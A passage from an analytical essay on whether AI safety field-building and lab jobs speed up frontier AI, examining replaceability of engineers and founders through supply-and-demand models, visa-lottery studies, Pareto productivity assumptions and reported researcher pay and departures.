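Refusal might also change what people regard as acceptable. Expert 3 thinks the field's culture would improve if conscientious people declined capabilities work until researchers had a better plan for controlling advanced AI, and that each one who takes such a job undermines this. The critic who wrote to 80,000 Hours similarly argued that if career advisers stopped recommending lab jobs and explained why, a whole community might see that it needed to restrict the labs' work. Recommending those jobs instead gives the labs a reputation for doing good, which helps them recruit other idealistic people.

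This effect doesn't depend on anyone being exceptional, so it could be the more important one for ordinary graduates. It is also harder to estimate, and neither Expert 3 nor the critic tried to. It could even work in the opposite direction. Some members of the effective altruism community have warned that shunning capabilities researchers, who greatly outnumber safety researchers, might turn them against safety work. If only the worried people leave, the labs' remaining staff will also care less about the danger on average.

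In the autumn of 2026 the same disagreement returned as a dispute over whether worried employees should quit. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". It says that someone who believes their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave at once and explain their concerns to the media and governments. The blogger Scott Alexander opposes it because he wants to keep open the option of letting more careful companies build as large a lead as possible, which they could then use to make their systems safer.

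Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander. He argues that precautions take money and time, so a company can take them only if it is ahead of its competitors. If the leading companies stopped, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. As an argument against resignations, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that engineers are replaceable, because resignations can make a careful lab lose its lead only if the people who leave are hard to replace. If the lab could fill their posts with equally good engineers, it would keep its lead but lose the departing employees' concern for safety.

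Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, defends resignations on different grounds. He considers it obvious that leaving a major lab while raising the alarm works, and thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. The benefit he has in mind comes largely from the warning, which hiring a replacement does not undo. A public resignation is therefore useful even from someone who is easy to replace, though a well-known researcher will get more attention than a recent graduate.

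### Founders

A lab's founder is the extreme case, because a founder creates jobs, raises money and gives rival companies a reason to move faster. Suppose a new lab employs 500 researchers, 250 of whom would not otherwise have worked at the frontier. Even if there was an 80% chance that somebody else would have started a similar company, the founders' expected contribution is 50 researchers, before counting any effect on competitors.

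For this reason, the most serious accusation against efforts to build the safety field is that they helped create the labs. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, products of such efforts, and that if the labs are counted, this work has probably done much more harm than good so far.

Some founders of AI labs had earlier ties to AI safety, though the strength of those ties varies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been an early participant in LessWrong and given talks about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Ngo. Dario Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team before co-founding Anthropic, and was a lead author of an influential paper on AI safety problems. Alexander (2026) notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies,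 and in some cases before the industry existed. He uses this as evidence that the warnings are sincere. The timing also supports the critics' point that concern about AI preceded the labs, but it doesn't establish that the labs would not exist without that concern.

Asya Bergal answered that the accounting has to be consistent. Anyone who blames field-building for the labs should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes, and she thinks the world would be worse off without that movement. She also doubts that AI would have arrived late enough without these efforts for society to use the extra time well. People would have faced the same dangers "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". (She expects any acceleration from now on to be much smaller, because so many others have become interested in AI.)

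Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, finds it quite plausible, though not obvious, that field-building has done more harm than good. He had earlier cited the community's part in founding the three labs among his reasons for closing Lightcone's shared offices. Like Bergal, he wants the benefits counted as broadly as the costs. The main benefit he names is the community's long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, which makes the community one of the few places people turn to when they want to understand AI. He thinks this may outweigh the harm from acceleration.

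Bergal and Habryka are right that the two sides of the account should use the same boundaries. But that doesn't tell us how large either side is, and both of their conclusions rest on a judgement about a world without the movement, which nobody can observe. That world might have had fewer labs and a later start, or labs run by people who had never thought about the risks.

Fellowships like MATS did not produce DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which started in 2010, 2015 and 2021, before the first full-scale MATS cohort in the summer of 2022. Books, online forums, conferences and donors may have played a part. This history shows that a community concerned about AI can help bring about new labs, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that a fellowship could too, but it is little evidence of how often that happens.

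Fellowships can produce founders. Marius Hobbhahn, who started the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". The programme gave him time to develop a research plan and introduced him to his first colleagues. A fellow who wanted to start a capabilities company could use the same time and contacts. One such company could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, and so might one safety organisation like Apollo.

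Mechanize is a recent example of people moving from a safety-related organisation to a capabilities business. Former staff of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, founded it in 2025 to build simulated workplaces and training data for AI systems that could take over whole jobs. Bergal counts Epoch among the larger organisations that do technical or policy work on AI safety. By November 2026 Mechanize was advertising for software engineers by sponsoring Decker's post against SURA, though Decker says his views are independent of the sponsor.

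Mechanize only partly fits the worry. It supplies material for training models and is not a frontier lab. The former Epoch staff who started it came from a research group, not straight from a fellowship, and people with their skills might have started a similar business from a university or a lab. Still, an organisation that pays people to study AI progress will give some of them the knowledge to contribute to it.

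Habryka expects some kinds of field-building to be very good for the world and others very bad. His rough test for telling them apart is whether a programme mostly moves people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or into positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. He offered this as the best short version of a more complicated judgement.

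The test covers the employer's incentives as well as the job title. A fellowship that sends people to a safety team at Anthropic could do badly on it, because the company earns its money from increasingly capable models, while one that trains independent evaluators or writers would do better. The test therefore accounts for people who join a lab for safety work and later change jobs within it. But it doesn't measure how good the next candidate was. A programme that fails the test by sending a hundred easily replaced engineers to the labs could still speed up AI less than one that passes and produces a single gifted founder of a new lab.

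## How many workers a lab gains when one more engineer enters the market

If a hundred more engineers go to work at the frontier labs, the labs grow by fewer than a hundred, because some of them take posts that other people would have filled. The number of extra posts filled for each additional person who seeks one is called j. In 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan used the textbook model of supply and demand to explain how to estimate j for any occupation.

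### Deriving j from supply and demand

The model starts with many employers and many equally skilled workers. The wage settles where the number of people employers want to hire equals the number who want the work. When one more engineer becomes willing to work at that wage, there is one person too many, so the wage falls slightly. The labs can then afford to hire more people, and some people who had wanted the work decide to do something else.

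Let a be the number of extra people the labs hire for each unit by which the wage falls, and b the number of other people who stop seeking the work. (A unit might be $10,000 a year.) If the wage falls by x units, the labs want ax more people than before. The number of people seeking the work has risen by one and then fallen by bx. The wage stops falling when these two changes are equal:

ax = 1 − bx, so x = 1 / (a + b)

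The number of added jobs is ax, which gives

j = a / (a + b)

If a is 1 and b is 3, the wage falls by a quarter of a unit and j is 0.25. On average, every four new engineers add one post and displace three people, who go elsewhere. If a and b are equal, j is 0.5. Whatever the slopes, j stays between 0 and 1.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan accepts that employers usually won't change salaries because of one extra engineer. But if a thousand extra engineers would affect how many people the labs hire, some of them must change a lab's decision, and each has on average a thousandth of the total effect. It is easier to accept that a training programme affects hiring, because it sends out a whole cohort at a time.

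### What a vast pool of talent implies

Defenders of safety programmes who say that labs can draw on a vast pool of talent are in effect claiming that b is large. If a small fall in the wage led 19 people to go elsewhere for every one the labs added, j would be 1/20.

The size of b depends on how many qualified people are close to indifferent between a lab job and their next best option, so the number of machine-learning engineers in the world doesn't determine it. Someone who would work at OpenAI for half the salary won't leave because the wage falls a little, so people like this add nothing to b, however many there are.

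O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expects j to be below 0.5 in banking and consultancy, where people can easily take their skills elsewhere, and perhaps between 0.5 and 1 in charities, where people care about the work itself. Lab engineers resemble both groups, because a trading firm or another software company would hire most of them, but some care a great deal about what they are building.

Economists have little evidence on how strongly people in particular occupations respond to pay. 80,000 Hours cites two studies of nurses. One estimated that when a hospital raises wages by 1%, the number of nurses willing to work there rises by between 1.3% and 3.8%. The other put the rise at only 0.1%. The formula also works with elasticities in place of a and b, so if employers' demand has an elasticity of 1, these estimates imply anything from a j of about 0.2 to one of 0.9. (Supply to one hospital is not the same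 as supply to nursing as a whole, but the range shows how little the model can say without good data.)

The value of a is just as uncertain. A lab that spends a fixed salary budget hires 1% more people when wages fall by 1%, so its elasticity of demand, a, is 1. If the supply of other workers has an elasticity of 3, j is again 0.25. A lab may instead decide how many researchers to hire based on the computing power it can give them. A small fall in wages would then hardly change its plans, and both a and j would be close to zero.

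There are only a handful of frontier labs, and a dominant employer may have to raise pay for its existing staff to attract more people. With straight-line supply and demand, this makes j smaller because the employer stops hiring sooner, although O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expects it to make j slightly larger. With a single dominant employer, j is a / (2a + b), which is a third instead of a half when a and b are equal. Frontier labs compete with one another and with the rest of the technology industry, so they are probably closer to the original formula.

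### Fixed headcounts and hiring bars

The model fails when the wage doesn't balance supply and demand. Britain has a nearly fixed number of training places for doctors and barristers each year, so one more applicant adds no place and j is close to zero. The same happens when an employer pays more than it needs to fill its posts, perhaps to keep good staff. More qualified people then want the jobs than can have them, and another candidate doesn't increase the number hired. Lab salaries are high enough to make this plausible.

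The number of workers one entrant adds can differ between stages of the same career. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan argues that someone who enters medical school doesn't increase the number of medical students, but that a newly qualified British doctor adds perhaps half a doctor to the workforce, close to an earlier estimate of 0.6. Similarly, one more applicant to the MATS fellowship mostly displaces another, because the cohort has a limited size. MATS sets that size, so it can add trained people to the job market by enlarging the cohort.

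Under threshold hiring, an employer takes everyone who meets its standard instead of filling a fixed headcount, so j is close to 1. This makes sense when a good hire is worth far more than their salary and a poor one does real damage. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan gives the charity evaluator GiveWell and the trading firm Jane Street as examples.

Training also matters more under threshold hiring. Suppose a fellowship improves an engineer just enough to meet a lab's standard. If the lab has a fixed headcount, the engineer takes a job that someone else would have had. If the lab hires everyone who meets the standard, it gains one more employee than it would have had otherwise.

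However, a lab that raises its bar whenever more good people apply really has a fixed headcount, like the safety organisations that are short of supervisors. Other labs may fall in between. If a lab received ten more strong applications and hired six more people as a result, its j would be 0.6. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan thinks true threshold hiring is rare for entry-level jobs and becomes more likely as people gain specialised skills.

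In the 2015 article by 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd gave replaceability less weight, partly because when someone turns down a skilled job, often "the role simply won't be filled at all". He also worried that the old argument had put people off useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours itself.

Because the importance of replaceability varies so much between jobs, Todd thought people should either study the particular case in detail or rely on other considerations, such as how well a job suits them. Among other things, he suggested asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

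That is the right question, but an employer may not know the answer. A manager who says a post is hard to fill might leave it empty for a year, or might hire someone slightly less impressive after a month. Todd's article also predates the frontier labs' rapid growth. So does everything else 80,000 Hours has archived under replaceability, the latest of which is a podcast from November 2020.

### Following the displaced candidate

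An engineer who loses out on a job at Anthropic to a fellowship graduate will probably find work elsewhere, possibly at another frontier lab. That lab may create a post for the engineer or turn away someone it would otherwise have hired. Looking only at Anthropic would miss any post created elsewhere.

Suppose each person who joins a frontier lab has a chance p of adding a post there and otherwise displaces someone. The displaced person goes to another frontier lab with chance r, where the same thing happens again. Adding up the posts along the whole chain gives

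j = p + (1 − p)r × p + … = p / [1 − (1 − p)r]

If p is 0.2 and displaced candidates never go to another frontier lab, j is 0.2. If half of them do, j rises to 0.33, and if nine in ten do, it rises to 0.71. If every displaced candidate keeps trying frontier labs until one has room, j is 1, no matter how rarely any one lab adds a post. The supply-and-demand formula gives the same result, because b is zero when nobody leaves the market, which makes a / (a + b) equal to 1.

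Even if one lab would easily have found someone else, an additional engineer could still have a large effect on the labs as a group. Defenders of the replaceability argument also need to show that the people who miss out on the job end up outside the frontier labs.

Counting at one lab can also overstate the gain. When OpenAI hires a researcher from Google DeepMind, OpenAI may grow by one while DeepMind shrinks by one. The labs together gain nobody unless DeepMind hires a replacement from outside.

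A displaced candidate who goes to a start-up, a university or another industry adds nothing further to j, which covers only frontier labs, but may still contribute to AI progress. An engineer at a start-up might build tools that the labs buy, and an academic might publish a method that they use. Someone who goes to a bank or a hospital is less likely to help the labs. If most displaced candidates stay close to frontier AI, j understates the graduate's total effect on AI progress.

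More skilled workers can also lead to more firms. *Skilled Immigration Frictions as a Barrier for Young Firms* (2024) uses a model of the American economy to estimate the effect of removing the main government obstacles to hiring skilled foreigners. Average productivity rises, mainly because more young firms start and survive while older, less productive ones close. If a larger supply of engineers helped a new frontier lab start, a count of jobs at existing labs would not include the jobs it added.

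### Visa lotteries as a test

Todd asks what an employer would do without its chosen candidate, and a visa lottery involving thousands of American firms offers evidence. The H-1B visa lets a firm employ a particular foreign graduate for three years. When firms apply for more visas than the annual limit allows, the immigration agency draws lots. A firm that loses can't hire the person it chose, so it has to find someone else or go without. Because the draw is random, comparing the later staff numbers of winning and losing firms shows how far the losers made up for the missing person.

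Doran, Gelber and Isen (2021), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, studied the visa lotteries of 2005 and 2006. In those years the agency drew lots only among applications that arrived on the day the limit was reached, a day firms could not predict. The sample covers 2,750 firms and 7,243 applications. For each firm, they subtracted the number of visas it could expect to win from the number it won. They then used tax records to see whether luckier firms ended up with more staff.

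Each extra visa a firm won reduced the number of other workers there by about 1.5. This would mean that winning made firms smaller, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with one worker replacing one other. Other methods that Doran and colleagues tried gave between 0.7 and 1.5 displaced workers per visa. Winning firms did not obtain noticeably more patents either.

*The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan, Morales and colleagues, 2025) came to a different conclusion. It studied the much larger lottery of April 2007, when firms submitted 123,480 applications for 65,000 visas, and followed about 20,000 firms in census data. Each extra win increased a firm's total staff by 0.83 workers, and the difference lasted at least five years. Firms with fewer than ten employees grew by one worker per win, while larger firms grew much less. Firms that won all their applications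 were also 2.5 percentage points more likely to stay in business than firms that lost all of them.

Most of the added workers, however, did not have university degrees. Each win added about 0.3 foreign-born graduates and 0.1 American-born ones, although the second figure is not clearly different from zero. The relevant figure for engineers and researchers is therefore about 0.4, not 0.83. The gain in foreign-born graduates was well below one, perhaps partly because some losing firms hired immigrants by other routes and some winners never received the person they sponsored.

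The table converts each result into the change in a firm's own staff, counting the person with the visa.

| Study and method | Change in staff per extra visa or lottery win |
|---|---|
| Doran and colleagues: lotteries of 2005 and 2006 | −0.5 (consistent with 0) |
| Doran and colleagues: applying just before the limit or on the day itself | −0.5 |
| Doran and colleagues: lottery of 2007 | +0.3 |
| Doran and colleagues: changes in the national limit | −0.25 |
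| Doran and colleagues: the same firms over time | +0.1 |
| Mahajan and colleagues: lottery of 2007, all staff | +0.83 |
| Mahajan and colleagues: lottery of 2007, graduates only | about +0.4 |

The two teams disagree even about the 2007 lottery, so the choice of year can't fully explain the difference. Part of the problem is that the agency returned the losing applications without recording them. Both teams had to use an earlier form to estimate how many applications each firm had submitted, and firms often file that form without going on to apply. Doran and colleagues counted about 1.63 forms for every application.

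Mahajan and colleagues did more to correct for this. For example, they removed forms that belonged to renewals and dropped firms whose number of wins was too unlikely given their apparent number of applications. They also found that luckier firms grew more after the 2020 lotteries, for which complete records exist. Doran and colleagues had complete records for 2005 and 2006 and a clean random draw, but far fewer firms. Neither result is easy to dismiss, and a firm-level figure between 0 and 0.4 for graduates seems a fair reading of both.

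Some of this applies to AI labs. Firms that apply for H-1B visas often argue that they can't get the same skills elsewhere, but in the study by Doran and colleagues, the firms that lost the visa lottery apparently found other workers. That is a reason to be skeptical when a lab complains of a talent shortage.

But most of the applications in Doran and colleagues' study were for systems analysis and programming jobs, at salaries closer to those of technical support staff than of software engineers. Such workers are probably easier to replace than someone who can run a large training experiment. Mahajan and colleagues found stronger growth at firms with high wages, high productivity and skilled staff, which describes a frontier lab well. But they also found much weaker growth at larger firms, and the leading labs are fairly large.

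Both studies also compare winning firms with losing firms and do not follow displaced workers through the labour market. If a winning firm turned away a programmer who then joined a competitor, the firm's staff numbers would show one-for-one replacement even though the industry had gained a worker. For the frontier labs together, j could therefore be higher than the lottery figures. If the chance of adding a post at one lab is 0.4 and half of the displaced candidates go to another frontier lab, the chain formula gives a j of about 0.57.

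### Soviet mathematicians in American universities

Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied a case closer to frontier research, and covered a whole field instead of single employers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about 7 for the American mathematicians already working there.

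The two countries had long specialised in different parts of mathematics, because the Soviet government restricted contact with the West. Some Americans therefore suddenly faced many new competitors, while others in fields such as statistics faced few. Borjas and Doran compared the two groups before and after 1992. The Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics published less, and more of them moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The effects were largest for young mathematicians, and those at institutions that hired an émigré became about ten percentage points more likely to move.

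The number of posts hardly changed in response. Between the academic years 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates rose from 6,008 to 6,147 across the mathematics departments that train PhD students, but fell from 3,740 to 3,613 at the 82 highest-ranked departments. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians join the American community, and all of them refused.

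Total output hardly changed either. Based on their earlier careers, the Americans were expected to publish about 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, but they published 8,875. The émigrés added about 370, bringing the total to roughly 9,245, which is not clearly different from the prediction.

This fits a fixed headcount, except that replacing ordinary researchers with outstanding ones should still have increased output. One possible reason it didn't is that journals have limited space and readers have limited attention, so the émigrés' papers may have crowded out others. In that case, mathematical knowledge could have grown even though the number of papers did not.

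Comparing the Soviet case with AI labs mainly shows how strongly the result depends on the employer's finances. A university couldn't earn back the cost of an extra mathematician, and tenured staff kept their posts for decades. A frontier lab can raise money from investors when it has a promising use for more people, so its headcount should respond more than Harvard's did. But a lab that can't give new researchers enough computing power may be like a department with no vacant posts. The Soviet case suggests that j can be close to zero even for exceptionally able people, and is more likely to be when something other than talent limits an organisation's size.

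### How frontier labs decide whom to hire

The best evidence would be how many qualified people apply for each job, how long jobs stay open, and whether managers have limits on headcount. Frontier labs do not appear to publish this information. The number of applications alone would not help much, because a thousand applicants might include fifty good ones or none. Teichman's interviews with AI safety employers also suggested that an employer can have both a strict hiring standard and a headcount limit.

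Public information about Anthropic shows some features of each model. Its headcount is certainly not fixed over time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that the median employee had been there only about nine months, and rapid hiring is the main reason. If this outsider's rough estimate is right and few people have left, the staff has about doubled in those nine months.

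But fast growth doesn't show that j is high. A lab might plan to add 1,000 people this year, receive applications from 3,000 who are good enough, and hire exactly 1,000. One more good applicant wouldn't change the number it hired, even though it was growing very quickly. Growth matters for j only if the lab would have hired fewer people when fewer good ones applied.

A lab between these cases fills all its posts eventually, but slowly. An extra candidate lets it fill a post sooner. Suppose the post would otherwise have stayed empty for four months and the job lasts three years. The lab gains four months of work out of 36, or a ninth of a job. This is a small effect for one person, but it would be much larger for posts that stay open for a year or more. A lab like this can sincerely complain about slow recruitment even when most of its staff are replaceable.

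Anthropic seems to be moving towards the case where an extra junior applicant adds little to its headcount. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as its use of AI agents has grown. Hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement rather than technical expertise alone. Junior posts may not have become scarce, since a smaller share of a fast-growing total can still mean more jobs, but the finding suggests that the company doesn't hire every young engineer who can pass a coding test.

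Motivation may also be part of the hiring standard. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Anthropic asks candidates a blunt question about money in interviews, and that chief executive Dario Amodei worries about people joining for the wrong reasons. If the company turns away skilled applicants who mainly want the pay, it has fewer people to hire from than the total number of able engineers.

This weakens the defenders' argument that engineers who don't care about AI risk can easily fill capabilities posts, because a lab that selects for motivation will not treat them as equal substitutes for engineers who do care. Graduates of safety programmes are likely to do well on such a test, so they may be harder to replace at Anthropic than at a lab that hires on skill alone. But one interview question is weak evidence, since candidates can prepare a good answer, and it isn't evidence about OpenAI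 or Google DeepMind.

For a newly trained engineer, a j of between 0.1 and 0.5 seems the most reasonable guess. The low end fits a lab that would have filled the post within a few months anyway, and the high end fits Mahajan and colleagues' figures for graduates, adjusted somewhat for displaced candidates who join other frontier labs. For an experienced specialist whose post might otherwise stay empty for years, j could be close to 1. If the next candidates are just as good, ten newly trained engineers who take capabilities jobs would add the labour of one to five people to the frontier labs.

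## How much better the best researchers are than the next in line

The labour a trainee adds to the frontier labs also depends on the gap between the trainee's productivity, q, and that of the candidate they displace, q′. Critics think this gap is large for the people who matter most, and defenders think it is negligible for nearly everyone. A simple model shows how both could be right.

### A model with 1,000 posts

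Suppose the frontier labs can rank all possible candidates by productivity and hire the top 1,000, and that productivity follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3. Doubling the required productivity then cuts the number of people who qualify to an eighth (2³ = 8), and raising it tenfold cuts the number to a thousandth (10³ = 1,000). Economists use the same kind of curve to describe large incomes and city populations.

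If 1,000 people are above the labs' hiring bar, about one of them should be at least ten times as productive as the bar requires. So the best researcher is typically about ten times as productive as the 1,001st candidate, who just misses out, while the 1,000th researcher is almost exactly as productive as that candidate. On average, the person in place k is 3k / (3k − 1) times as productive as the person one place below. This ratio is 1.5 for the top researcher, about 1.03 for the 10th and about 1.0003 for the 1,000th.

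The steps are so small near the bar because many researchers there are almost equally good. Half of the 1,000 researchers are less than 26% better than the first person to miss out, so moving down one place there makes almost no difference to a lab. At the top, a few people are spread over a much wider range, so each step is large.

As in the earlier example with 100 posts, the labs fill any gap with the next person below the bar, so q′ is always the productivity of the 1,001st candidate. The average researcher in the model is 1.5 times as productive as that candidate. The last two columns are in units of the average researcher, and the final column assumes j = 0.3, the middle of the range suggested above for newly trained engineers.

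| Place among the 1,000 | Productivity compared with the 1,001st candidate | Labour gained if no post is added (q − q′) | Labour gained if j = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 times | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 4.6 times | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.2 times | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 1.3 times | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.0003 times | 0.0002 | 0.2 |

Critics are right about the top ten researchers, for whom the next candidate is a poor substitute, and defenders are right about the bottom few hundred, whom the next candidate would nearly match. A researcher picked at random from the 1,000 adds, on average, a third of an average researcher's output even if no post is added, and the top 100 account for nearly half of that gain. So a programme has a much larger effect if its graduates are spread evenly through the labs' ranks than if they all just clear the hiring bar.

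The exponent of 3 is an assumption, and the results for the best researchers are sensitive to it. With an exponent of 1.5, the best researcher would be about 100 times as productive as the 1,001st candidate, and the top ten would do about a fifth of all the work, compared with a twentieth when the exponent is 3. The belief that a handful of people drive frontier progress requires an exponent of around 1.5. The exponent makes little difference near the hiring bar, where the person in place 1,000 would still be less than 0.1% better than the next.

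Whether a large pool of talent helps the defenders also depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose productivity varied like height, with most people near the average and almost nobody far from it. Statisticians call such a distribution thin-tailed, and the Pareto distribution heavy-tailed. If the average were 100 and the standard deviation 15, the best of 10,000 candidates would be about 32% better than the 1,001st. In a pool of a million, the best would be only 18% better, because so many others would be close behind. With the Pareto distribution, the best person is about ten times as good as the 1,001st in either pool. A larger pool gives the labs better staff in both cases, but it makes the best people easier to replace only if the tails are thin.

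### Pay offers in 2025 and 2026

Labs have behaved as if the best researchers were far better than the next in line. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a new superintelligence group and, according to Fortune (2025), kept a "literal list" of the researchers he wanted. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collected the reported offers. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a university programme, reportedly agreed to $250 million over four years. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years.

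Meta called the report about Tulloch "inaccurate and ridiculous". Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, dismissed reports of a $100 million signing bonus as "fake news". Much of the pay was in shares, so its value depended on Meta's later success. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) reported claims that several of Tulloch's colleagues had offers ranging from $200 million to more than $1 billion, and that none accepted. Meta said it had approached only a handful of people at their company and made one sizeable offer. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

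Even if the reported figures are heavily exaggerated, the best-paid researchers earn far more than their colleagues. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, puts the average share-based pay of an OpenAI employee at about $1.5 million. Deitke's reported deal comes to $62.5 million a year, about 40 times as much.

Pay in China is just as uneven. According to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the market for AI researchers, each company's model team has a few people on more than 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million). Below them, each large company has 10 to 20 people on more than 10 million, and ordinary researchers earn 2 to 3 million. With an exponent of 3, there would be about 1,000 people above 10 million yuan for each one above 100 million. The reported ratio is closer to five to one. But the figures for the top are unreliable. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves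 China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the highest annual packages at 20 million yuan, a fifth of the 100 million in the other report.

A company has no reason to offer $250 million if it can hire someone equally useful for $1 million, so large offers are good evidence that employers think a few people are hard to replace. They are much weaker evidence of how productive those people are, because a small advantage can justify much higher pay when a lot of money rests on someone's decisions. 宁 (2026) reports in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend over $700 billion on data centres and AI chips in 2026, or an average of over $175 billion each. At a company spending that much, a researcher paid $62.5 million a year would cover their salary by making the equipment about 0.04% more productive than the next candidate would have.

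Some of the money also pays for secrets. Chinese researchers speak of a model's recipe, which includes the mix of training data, the choice of method and the record of what failed. A single full-scale experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, so a company saves a lot by hiring someone who already knows the result. 智能涌现's report gives the example of Zhou Chang, who had worked on training models with images and video at Alibaba and moved to ByteDance in the second half of 2024. ByteDance then improved quickly in this area, and the work became the basis of its video model, Seedance. Zhou may have been very hard to replace at ByteDance, but mainly because of experience that Alibaba had paid for. A new graduate of a safety programme knows few such secrets, although a fellow whose mentor works at a lab may learn some.

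Rivalry raises pay further. 宁 argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a competitor got the person. On this view, the premium goes to researchers who can relieve the companies' current bottleneck, and a researcher can lose it when the bottleneck changes, even if they are as able as before. Keeping someone away from a rival is worth money to a lab but doesn't help the labs as a group progress. A famous recruit may also attract other researchers and reassure investors, which benefits the lab more than the field.

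Deitke's case is harder to explain away, because he did not come from a competing frontier lab. At the Allen Institute for AI, he started Molmo, a chatbot that works with images as well as text. He then co-founded a start-up, Vercept, and Meta hired him from there. Meta was presumably paying mostly for his ability, or at least for its guess about his ability. So some people early in their careers do look exceptional to the labs. But Deitke already had a visible achievement, and Meta found him without a safety fellowship.

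### How many people can do the work

Recruiters often say that few people can lead work at the frontier. A headhunter told 智能涌现 that only 200 people in China can lead pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. A ByteDance HR employee said the company's 2024 list of recruitment targets had a few hundred names. Matt Ward, who runs recruitment at the coding-tool company Cursor, starts by assuming that only 50 people in the world can do a given job well and pursues those 50, according to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026).

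These are rules of thumb from people whose business is finding rare talent, so they probably err on the low side. Even if they are accurate, they don't show that each person is irreplaceable. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining. If 200 people can lead this work, there are about 17 for each company. A company that needs five such leaders would have more than three candidates for every post, though most of them already work for a competitor.

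The number of experienced people also depends on how many large training runs there have been. Nobody can learn to manage 10,000 chips without access to that many, and only a few companies can provide it. Many engineers outside the 200 might do the job well after a year of working with someone who has done it. So q′ is low for a lab that needs a leader next month and higher for one that can wait. The delay does set a lab back, but only temporarily, and the lab can avoid some of it by training its own leaders.

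Lists of contributors to published models have a similar limitation. They show who took part, but not whether a colleague could have done the same work. Cheng Ye'an, a former researcher at the Chinese company Zhipu, is listed as an author on the technical report for K3, a model by the rival company Moonshot. Industry sources told 智能涌现 that Cheng mainly worked on training the model to write software as an agent, which had been Zhipu's strength. Their account is useful evidence about Cheng's contribution, which the list alone would not provide.

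### What happened when senior people left

Departures test this more directly, since they show what a lab does without someone. OpenAI has lost nine of its eleven founding members, and 钟 estimates that about 50 of its researchers and engineers went to Anthropic and Meta in a single year. OpenAI is still one of the leading labs, so enough others were able to continue the work to keep it there.

In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known scientists within a week. Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who led the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell more than 6% the following Monday.

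Investors may have concluded that the two were very hard to replace. But 财联社's *OpenAI、Anthropic左右开弓挖人 谷歌遭遇近一年最惨一跌* (2026) lists other reasons for worry at the time, including Google's weak position in AI coding tools, its heavy borrowing and share sales to pay for AI, and a possible price war with Microsoft. Google's troubles in coding began before the two resigned, so the resignations can't have caused them. Shazeer had left once before, in 2021, and Google brought him back in 2024 through a $2.5 billion licensing deal with his start-up. That price covered the start-up's technology as well as his return.

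Departures hurt small labs more because a start-up has few people who can take over from a founder, whereas OpenAI has many. Thinking Machines Lab lost four co-founders within a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, cited exhaustion when she left in July 2026 and was reportedly at OpenAI two days later, leading research on self-improving AI.

At the other extreme, ordinary turnover can be very high while the number of researchers changes little. 宁 cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, although the figures don't measure whether the newcomers were as good as those who left.

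We can't see how any of these labs would have done if the person had stayed. OpenAI might have been further ahead if its founders had stayed. Most of the people who left also went to another frontier lab, so the labs as a group kept their labour. We have to look at other sciences to learn what happens when a field loses someone altogether.

### Studies of scientists who died or lost their posts

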